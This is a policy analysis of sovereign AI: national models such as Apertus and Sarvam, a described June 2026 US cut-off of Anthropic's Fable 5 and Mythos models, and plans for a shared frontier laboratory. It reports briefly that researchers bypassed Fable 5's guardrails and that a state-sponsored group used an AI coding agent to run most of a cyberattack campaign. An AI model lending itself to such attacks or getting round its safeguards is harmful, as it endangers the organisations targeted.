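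In early 2026 Sarvam released two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 and 105 billion parameters. It reports that the larger one has about 10 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. That is about a ninth of the compute for Apertus and a few per cent of the chip time the government had promised. Sarvam concentrated on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages and on speech, because many Indians would rather talk to a public service than type.

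Sarvam's own comparisons favour its models in Indian languages, but the company chose the tests and the rival models. Evidence of use is slightly stronger. Chatham House says India's strategy aims to improve public services such as healthcare and agriculture, and is closely tied to digital systems such as Aadhaar, the national identity scheme. In March 2025, the authority that runs Aadhaar agreed to use Sarvam's technology for voice services in ten languages, on servers the authority controls. Sarvam had not yet trained its large models, so the agreement shows demand for services in Indian languages, which a company could also provide by adapting a foreign model.

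### Whether general models are already good enough

Sceptics argue that foreign general-purpose models now handle these languages well enough, and for large languages the sceptics are mostly right. Nemotron 3 Super scored 71 in Indonesian before AI Singapore modified it, and it is far from the strongest open-weight model. Llama beat Apertus on questions about Switzerland. A government that serves speakers of Indonesian, German or Portuguese would probably get more from the best open-weight model than from a weaker model of its own.

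Small languages are different, because a model that scores 5 in Burmese is practically useless in that language, and few foreign companies have a commercial reason to improve it. But these cases support further training of an existing model much more than training one from scratch. Further training multiplied SEA-LION's Burmese score by six for the price of a used car, and spending a thousand times as much would be hard to justify for the language alone.

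Auditability is a better argument for a model like Apertus. When a developer releases only the weights, users can test the model's answers but cannot check whether its training data contained medical records, pirated books or the questions used to test it. Anyone can check this with Apertus, which matters to researchers and to a hospital or court that may one day have to justify its choice of model. EPFL used Apertus as one basis for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical models. Most ministries would probably prefer better answers to auditability, and Teo and Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy both say that openness sacrifices some quality because the developer cannot use data it is unable to publish.

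Control is a weaker reason to build a national model than it seems. Ticino's files stay confidential because the canton doesn't send them to a commercial provider, and they would be just as safe with any open-weight model run on the same servers. Building a model also lets a state control what the model learns and how it behaves. The Swiss team publishes the principles it trains Apertus to follow, so citizens can object to them. Other governments may be less open, and Chatham House warns that an authoritarian state could use a national model to automate censorship and surveillance.

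Building a model teaches engineers skills that they can't learn by downloading one and that are harder to get any other way. When the Swiss team began training at scale, its speed fluctuated wildly. The engineers traced this to slow file storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver, and they also patched an operating system error that had been crashing machines. By the end, 4,096 chips ran at 80 per cent of the efficiency of a very small cluster. With this experience, the engineers could judge a supplier's claims or help run a larger project. AI Singapore's team learned how to collect data, train and test with little more than 100 chips at a time. That many chips can keep a model current but can't build a large one.

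The experience gained from training a national model has to be worth more than the other uses of the same computers. Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power for AI, and Lavrovsky concedes that people disagree about whether it should. Some of the money might also do more good elsewhere. Liip's chatbot gave the wrong population for Zurich partly because its search software had picked an outdated source, which a better model would not have fixed. A government could first adapt an existing model, as SEA-LION does, and find out where it still fails its users. It would then know whether training its own model was likely to help.

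## The American cut-off of frontier models in June 2026

A state that adapts or rents foreign models depends on others continuing to supply them. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop serving its two most advanced models to foreigners, allies included, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours. The government lifted the order 18 days later.

### From Project Glasswing to the restoration

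Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the company considered them too dangerous for general release. In April, through Project Glasswing, it gave an early version called Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays a Financial Times report, lists Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among those countries. Soon afterwards Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes as essentially Mythos with guardrails.

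Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, then found a way past the guardrails. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

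| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Mythos to new partners. President Trump issues an executive order on voluntary review of new models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires licences for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
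| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. Mythos 5 remains available only to approved organisations |

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accepted conditions that it look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

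OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The government later dropped this restriction too.

The executive order of 2 June directs the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. Developers now know, however, that the government has other measures it can use if they decline. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

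### The legal basis

American export law covers technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

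Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence for exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for an order that applied equally to Canadians and Russians. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, had at least given eighteen close allies preferential access.

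It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

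The government could argue that giving users access to a model releases its technology, because they can distil the model from its outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. The export rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it. The government could also argue that some outputs are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein points out that this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such outputs, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

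An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Even a strong case would have helped foreign users little in the short term, because Anthropic complied the same evening and courts rarely move that fast. Congress could also give the department the power it lacks.

### Who lost access

To comply, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States unless they were permanent residents. A typical account records an email address and a means of payment, and a business account may serve employees from a dozen countries. Many people also use Anthropic's models through other companies' products, and Anthropic may not know who they are. HSF Kramer reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes' notice.

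Everyone, including American customers, therefore lost both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) refers to "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had lost Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual remedy. The order even barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the fault.

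Anthropic's other models kept working, which limited the damage. The effect on Glasswing's foreign partners is less clear. The order named Mythos 5, but they had been promised the earlier Mythos Preview, so some may have kept access to it.

### How allied governments reacted

Five days after the order, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the leaders of the G7 countries and the heads of several AI companies at Évian. He said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He urged Trump not to keep the best AI for the United States and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

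The European Commission accepted that dangerous models might need controls but objected to discrimination against allies. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the order arrived just as the European Union was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and critical minerals. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability "the central question for our national security and defence".

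Governments that changed their policies or budgets because of the cut-off are harder to find. The European Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, without confirmed financing, and that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September may not have been a response to the cut-off, since Nolan reported on 16 June that the company was already in talks about a sum of that size.

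Macron's promise is the clearest financial commitment tied to the cut-off. South Korea's 4.7 trillion won for a frontier programme and Canada's stake in Cohere both came later in the year. The order probably made such spending easier to defend, but South Korea's science minister justified his programme by citing the growing gap between countries with and without frontier AI, which was already a concern before June.

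Companies reacted quickly. Lawfare reports that China's Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Japan's Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the cut-off can only have changed the timing of the release and the advertising.

### Security work that needs the best models

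Cyber defence is the best-documented case for assured access. Attackers and defenders search large programs for the same undiscovered flaws. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Anthropic expects many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, and warns that some could release them without safeguards. Until then, defenders with access have a head start. Losing access for 18 days shortens it by 5 to 10 per cent, while a permanent cut-off would end it.

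Countries without access still share some of the benefit, because when an American company fixes a browser or an operating system, users everywhere get the update. But nobody abroad is likely to check software that only one country uses, such as its tax system or its power companies' control software. A state that had lost the best models would have to search this code for flaws with weaker ones, while a hostile state with a frontier model searched it for ways in.

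Attackers already use AI for much of this work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, in a campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

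Much of the defence against such attacks does not require a frontier model. The campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which an ordinary IT department can fix if it has the time. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Open-weight models can already write detection rules and repair known flaws. But the best American models are far better at turning a flaw into a working attack, which defenders with thousands of flaws need to do to decide which to repair first.

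Critics of the order argued that the bypass revealed nothing special and that the shutdown hurt defenders. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who said the people behind the report were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI" and called the government's response an own goal. But if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, defenders could have used it for that work. Fable's guardrails also blocked many of the tasks Mythos excels at. Losing Fable for 18 days was probably an inconvenience for most foreign security teams, few of which ever had Mythos, the model whose loss would matter.

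There is less evidence outside cyber security. Narayan mentioned drones and counter-drone systems, but drones rely on small specialised models on board because they have to keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. A cut-off of cloud services would not ground them, though it might slow the engineers who write their software. Intelligence agencies can translate and summarise intercepted documents with open-weight models on their own machines, and have good reason to keep such material off a foreign company's servers. Frontier models may matter a great deal for military planning or weapons design, but governments publish little about either.

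### How likely another cut-off is

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the order was probably about security and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. EFF, an American digital rights group, sees the order as part of a campaign against Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its models for autonomous killing or domestic surveillance. Both explanations are consistent with Americans losing access to the models too.

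Neither is very reassuring for an ally. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that the order treated Canada, Britain and Japan like everyone else despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. If the US government cut off its closest allies over a dispute that did not involve them, it could certainly do so over one that did. When the government first relaxed the order on 26 June, Anthropic announced that the approved users of Mythos 5 were American organisations.

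The strongest reason to expect restraint from Washington is that American developers need foreign customers to help pay for their data centres. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole industry. CEPA's *Mythos Danger* argues that the damage will be difficult to undo, because customers in Europe and Asia are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Anthropic's accounts show little sign of this so far. Its revenue rose by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which began on the day Fable returned. Revenue might have risen faster without the cut-off, but customers evidently did not leave in large numbers, so the government has little evidence that a short ban is expensive.

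Revenue also protects large markets better than small ones. Denmark, which Trump has pressed to give up Greenland, accounts for very little of any developer's sales. The June order was unusually damaging to the United States because it depended on nationality. An order that listed countries would be much easier to carry out, since American developers already refuse to serve some places. American customers would also keep their access and have less reason to complain.

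Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, expects tighter restrictions if progress speeds up and the American lead grows, because security agencies will want to limit models with stronger military uses. Allied governments might then get access that their companies and citizens do not. Older models stayed on sale throughout the June cut-off, and Mythos remained restricted after Fable came back. Partial restrictions like these seem more likely in future than a complete cut-off.

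A rough calculation for France suggests that the risk of a cut-off would justify building a frontier developer only if long cut-offs were frequent. Suppose that access to the best models, rather than the next best, is worth 1 per cent of national income, or about $33 billion a year. Losing it for 18 days would cost $1.6 billion, well below the $7 billion to $15 billion a year that a developer needs to keep up with the leaders. A year-long cut-off would cost more than a year of the programme, so France would have to expect one about every two to five years for the programme to pay as insurance, even if it were certain to succeed. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the chance that a cut-off comes during a military crisis, when it would do the most harm.

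### Whether China could restrict its own models

Chinese open-weight models are the obvious substitute when American ones become unavailable, but Beijing could also limit what its companies release. China already restricts exports of some technologies. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It has regulated generative AI services since 2023, and Compliance Week argues that it could control which models leave the country with just a few additions to those rules.

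For now, China has commercial reasons to keep its models open. Open models win foreign users for its companies, and American restrictions make them more attractive. This could change if Chinese models became as dangerous as Mythos. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* reports that a Chinese model released in June may already match Mythos in cyber security. British and American government tests in July suggest otherwise, at least for open-weight models, since even Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might reconsider if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

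A Chinese restriction would work more slowly than the American one. Beijing could order companies to shut down their online services overnight, but a ministry that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers would keep it and lose access only to later models. If open-weight models were four months behind the frontier when the releases stopped, the ministry's copy would be sixteen months behind a year later, unless another developer published something better.

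## Proposals for a shared frontier laboratory

If France funded a frontier developer alone, the programme would be worth its cost as insurance only if France expected a year-long cut-off every two to five years. The European Union's economy is about six times as large as France's, so if every member paid in proportion to the size of its economy, France's share of the $7 billion to $15 billion a year would be $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The programme would then be worth its cost if France expected one such cut-off every 13 to 28 years. Both calculations assume that the laboratory succeeds.

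Sharing works because a model is easy to copy. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Ten partners can each pay a tenth of *C* and receive the whole model. But they have to divide much of *R*, the value left by a failed attempt, because the engineers and chips mostly stay in the countries that host them.

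### The Oxford blueprint

Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and 28 co-authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* in November 2025. They argue that a partnership of "bridge powers" could train frontier models, and that no other option gives these countries both competitive AI and control over it. A bridge power is any country with significant researchers, data and chips but too few of them to stay at the frontier alone. They do not list which countries would be members of the partnership.

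The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Member states would contribute money, chips, data or staff and could receive licences in proportion to their contributions. Governments would oversee the laboratory, and appointed leaders would run it without seeking consensus on each decision. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. That is a lot to leave undecided, because if the laboratory built a model as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, the members would have to agree within days on who may use it.

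The laboratory could also pre-train one shared base model and let companies in each country do the post-training for their own products. Ten countries would then pay for one pre-training run instead of ten. But xAI reportedly used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. At that ratio, each member would still have to do about half the training separately.

The *Blueprint* is most optimistic about talent. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The list covers people who label their Google Scholar profiles "machine learning". A Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years counts towards the 87. The figure therefore shows how many researchers have some tie to a bridge power, which is far more than would move to a shared laboratory. Citation counts also favour people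 who publish, whereas the engineers who know how to run 100,000 chips mostly work for companies that keep their methods secret.

### What the partners would have to spend

The *Blueprint* sets no total budget. It projects two costs by extending past trends from Grok 4 and from the cluster that trained Grok 3:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
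| Leading cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

The training estimate for 2026 was fairly accurate, since GPT-6 Astra's run would cost about $1.5 billion at the prices used earlier. The estimate for 2028 is less reliable because it assumes that costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. At Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5, the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion.

The cluster estimates are already far too low. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and a site like that costs roughly $44 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt of capacity. That includes buildings and power equipment, which the *Blueprint*'s figures leave out, but chips and servers make up most of it. The largest site of 2026 therefore probably cost more than the projection for 2028.

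Neither row is an annual budget. Anthropic's development compute alone now costs about $13 billion a year. The *Blueprint* cites more than €20 billion ($23 billion) in European Union commitments to AI computing. This would cover less than two years of Anthropic's development spending, even if all of it went to one laboratory.

Leicht asks in *The Moonshot* what a serious attempt would take, and arrives at about $500 billion over four years. He calls his numbers rough guesses. They do add up:

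| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and data centres for them | $275bn to $300bn |
| Electricity subsidies, dividends and other payments to keep voters on side | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25bn |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the data centres open | $25bn |
| Power generation, grid improvements and electricity | $13bn |
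| Access to foreign coding agents | $3bn |

The chips and data centres would cost $210 billion to $230 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Leicht expects inexperienced builders to pay more, so his figure is plausible. The staff budget comes to about $5 million a year for each of some 3,150 people. He sets pay this high partly because recruits would forfeit shares in their old companies.

Even this might not be enough to keep up. Three million such chips equal about 7.5 million H100s, and OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with global sales of AI chips, it will pass 7.5 million in the second half of 2027, well before Leicht's four years end. The project would need less computing power to serve customers, so it might keep pace until some time in 2028. Leicht acknowledges that American developers will add more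 computing power than they have scheduled.

He names the European Union, Canada and Australia as likely founding members. Together, $125 billion a year is about half a per cent of their national income. He leaves out Britain, Japan and South Korea at first because the United States could tempt them away with data centres or threaten their security. Members would irrevocably commit most of their money and chips in advance to discourage defection.

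Leicht's laboratory would be organised like a private company, under a small group of very well-paid founders. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the laboratory and would otherwise leave it alone. It would absorb the staff of companies such as Mistral and Cohere but not their management. Governments would own the laboratory in return for funding it and could later sell some of their shares.

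The weakest point in both plans is the supply of chips. The *Blueprint* assumes that its members can keep buying American chips. Leicht expects Washington to interfere once the project looks likely to succeed, and proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold its own exports, such as ASML's lithography machines. The threat would also give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the coalition, since Nvidia cannot make chips without those machines. He considers the threat very risky. It would also use up bargaining power that the same countries could use to secure guaranteed access to American models.

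### An American-led partnership

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed that allies join the United States instead of competing with it. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted in 2025) describes a partnership of the American government, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's financial contribution affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. The chips would be in the United States. The American government would make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could object or leave.

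Belfield thinks the United States would want partners because they would share the cost and because they control parts of the chip supply chain. The supply chain still matters, but the cost is now a weaker reason. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the largest American technology companies' spending on computing at $670 billion in 2026, and these companies raised that money without help from allied governments.

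The design has an obvious flaw for a state worried about a repeat of June 2026, because the government that ordered the cut-off would also run the partnership. A formal agreement might make another cut-off less likely, but the F-35 programme shows that even a partner that has paid its share can rely little on such an agreement. In 2019 Washington expelled Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles and withheld the jets it had ordered. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but were denied the bomb after the war.

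He also considers a joint project without the Americans. He calls it very much a second-best option, partly because East Asian countries rely on the United States for their defence. Still, he thinks a credible plan could persuade Washington to offer its allies better terms. But nobody in Washington will believe in a plan until it is fairly far advanced, so the allies would have to commit resources to it before they gained this leverage.

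### Training across several countries

Partners will want some of the chips in their own countries, which may mean training one model across distant sites. Sites hundreds of kilometres apart cannot divide a model between them as chips in one cluster do, because those chips must constantly exchange results over short, very fast connections. Instead, each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each training step, the sites must combine the changes they have calculated for every parameter so that all copies stay identical.

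For a model as large as Kimi K3, those changes take up as much space as the weights, about 5.6 terabytes. A dedicated line carrying one terabit a second would take 45 seconds to send them. A training step on a large cluster takes roughly 5 to 20 seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

Engineers can buy faster lines or exchange less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then shares only the total change. If the sites exchanged every hundred steps, each 45-second exchange would follow 500 to 2,000 seconds of work. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective, and published tests of the method have used models far smaller than frontier models.

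The largest training runs across several sites belong to companies that own the network connecting those sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra in several of its data centres in 2023, using about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, a nineteenth of GPT-6 Astra's total. OpenAI also pre-trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, but has not disclosed the compute. Runs over ordinary internet connections are much smaller. INTELLECT-1 was the largest published run of this kind when it finished in late 2024. The company Prime Intellect used up to 112 H100s on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 16,000 times less than GPT-6 Astra.

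A consortium with a few very large sites and good fibre between them would resemble Google more than Prime Intellect, so distance alone would not make the project unworkable. Belfield still expects a distributed cluster to cost more, run less efficiently and be harder to protect from spies. A sensible compromise would be to pre-train at one site and use the others for reinforcement learning, because those sites would only have to return the text of the model's attempts and occasionally receive updated parameters.

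The *Blueprint* also cites a French-British project on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This would let a hospital system contribute without sending patient records abroad, but it would not ease the shortage of chips.

### What Europe had by December 2026

The European Union's main computing project is its AI gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven of them, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips, for a headline investment of €30 billion. At Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia's GB200 systems, that many chips would cost about €38 billion.

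Little of the money is certain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the Union has committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the budget for the years after 2027. Private partners, not governments, must finance construction, relying on governments' promise to buy computing time once a site is running.

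These partners also need other customers, and the rules allow those to be large cloud companies from outside Europe, whose services can be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. So a gigafactory could open with European subsidies, American chips and an American company as its largest user.

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission had received no gigafactory bids and moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The Commission then gave bidders in one of the two categories until 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that this category includes a Spanish consortium with Telefónica and Banco Santander. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to be running by mid-2028. A year earlier, the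 *Blueprint* had counted on five gigafactories by 2027.

Europe's joint model projects are smaller. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 organisations and a budget of €37 million. Seven countries launched a more ambitious project, the European Future AI Initiative, in Paris on 2 December 2026. Its laboratory will start with more than €1 billion of public and private money and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. South Korea alone plans to put about three times as much public money into its frontier programme.

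| Project | Money | Chips | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories | €30 billion sought, €1 billion of EU money committed | At least 600,000 planned | No site chosen, no chips installed |
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany | About €500 million | 24,000 | Running, shared among many research projects |
| European Future AI Initiative | Over €1 billion | 100 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips | Launched, not yet open |

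The chip-hours come from a machine-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), and need confirming. If they are correct and 10 to 23 per cent of them go into final training runs, the laboratory could train a model with 1 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the type of chip. This is between the amounts used to train Mistral Large 4 and GPT-5.

JUPITER ranked as the world's fifth most powerful supercomputer in November 2026. If it ran nothing else, it would need almost two years to repeat Grok 4's training run. A second large machine, Alice Recoque in France, will arrive in 2027, a year later than the *Blueprint* expected, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

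### Galileo, CERN and Airbus

Galileo is the closest precedent in motive, because European governments built it even though GPS was free. They had planned to finish it in 2008 with private investors. The investors never agreed on terms, so in 2007 the European Union decided to fund it publicly, and the first services began only in December 2016. It has cost more than €10 billion. The delay did little harm, because a signal accurate to within a few metres was as useful in 2016 as it would have been in 2008. Phones can also combine Galileo and GPS signals, so Galileo did not have to be better than GPS to attract users.

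Galileo also shows that membership protects a country only while it lasts. Britain helped fund and build the system, then lost its right to the encrypted government service when it left the EU.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shares costs more simply. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, each has one vote on the governing council, and the laboratory publishes its results. It approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and began running it in 2008. Members tolerate this arrangement because the results have little direct military or commercial value, which Belfield considers the main flaw in comparing CERN to a shared AI laboratory. A member of an AI laboratory would want to know which other members could use the model for cyberattacks, and whether a neighbour's companies got it first.

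Airbus had to sell its products, so it is a better guide to commercial competition. French and German companies founded it in 1970, and Spanish and British ones joined later. Governments funded each aircraft's development with loans to be repaid from sales, and factories in each country built different parts. Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2003. It could take 33 years to catch up because airlines buy the same type of aircraft for decades, whereas a frontier model keeps its lead for months.

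Dividing the work was also expensive. When Airbus assembled the first A380s, the wiring did not fit, partly because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the design software. Deliveries slipped by about two years. The *Blueprint* cites ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, as another precedent, and the problem is worse there. Members supply components instead of money, and ITER's 2024 schedule moved the start of research from the 2020s to 2034. An AI laboratory that accepted whatever chips each member owned would risk the same trouble.

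### Whether a consortium could move fast enough

In late November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Even if the gigafactories are on schedule, they will open just after that. Public money would pay for up to a third of them, which would entitle governments to the equivalent of about 200,000 chips. If governments gave all of that to one laboratory, it could train models with 0.5 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in its first year, assuming chips as fast as the GB200 and the usual share for final runs. OpenAI used about that much for GPT-6 Astra, nearly three years earlier. The chips of 2028 will be several times faster than the GB200, but if frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will have grown more than eightyfold by mid-2029.

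Some of the delay is avoidable. xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months in 2024, and Leicht notes that Germany built a liquefied gas terminal in ten months after Russia cut supplies in 2022. He proposes starting on rented chips and public supercomputers while the data centres are being built. Belfield suggests ordering the next generation of chips in advance rather than competing for the current one.

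Partners could also build data centres wherever power is available soonest. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, a greater loss than if its electricity price doubled. They rank Germany as the slowest place to build, while Finland and Canada rank well. A coalition could therefore gain years by putting its chips in two or three countries where building is fast, if the other members agreed to pay for data centres abroad.

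The *Blueprint* relies less on speed. It proposes to look for methods that need less computing than the leaders use. The new European laboratory will do the same, studying new designs such as models of the physical world. Leicht thinks such bets belong in a broad portfolio but are unlikely to succeed, because a developer with more chips and researchers is more likely to find the new method first. A billion euros is a reasonable price for such a bet, but it would be a mistake to treat the laboratory as insurance against a cut-off.

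The two proposals disagree most sharply over *R*. The *Blueprint* says the investment "is not all-or-nothing", since even a failed attempt would bring researchers home and leave behind data and infrastructure. Leicht answers that a project which falls short of the frontier is not worth pursuing for the sake of sovereignty. He argues that a second-rank model will not replace the best American models if Washington withholds them, and that importing those models is cheaper than building one if Washington keeps them available.

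This overlooks an intermediate case. If American developers restricted their models and Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs, a joint model a year behind the frontier could be the best one available to the states that built it. Preparing for that would take a budget closer to Moonshot's or Mistral's than to $500 billion, and a few governments could fund it without waiting for the gigafactories.

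## The proposal to import and adapt instead of building

According to Reed, Leicht has worked out what a shared frontier laboratory would need but doubts that governments will build one. The usual alternative is to buy the best foreign models and concentrate on using them well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) describes adapting frontier AI to governments and economies as the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead.

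The argument for staying out of the frontier race has four premises:

1. The frontier is beyond the state's means.
2. An attempt that falls short yields little that the state could not get otherwise.
3. Foreign models will stay available on tolerable terms.
4. The money does more good elsewhere.

In the notation used earlier, *p* is then close to zero, *R* is small and *B* is large, so the state should abstain. This conclusion depends heavily on foreign models staying available. A second-rank domestic model adds little while better foreign ones are on sale. If those became unavailable, the domestic model could become valuable, and money spent on adopting AI would have bought less.

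### Premise 1: the frontier is beyond the state's means

For a state acting alone, this is mostly true. Leicht points out that today's clusters result from decisions made some time ago, so even the most ambitious programmes elsewhere would at best match the capacity America had a year earlier. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

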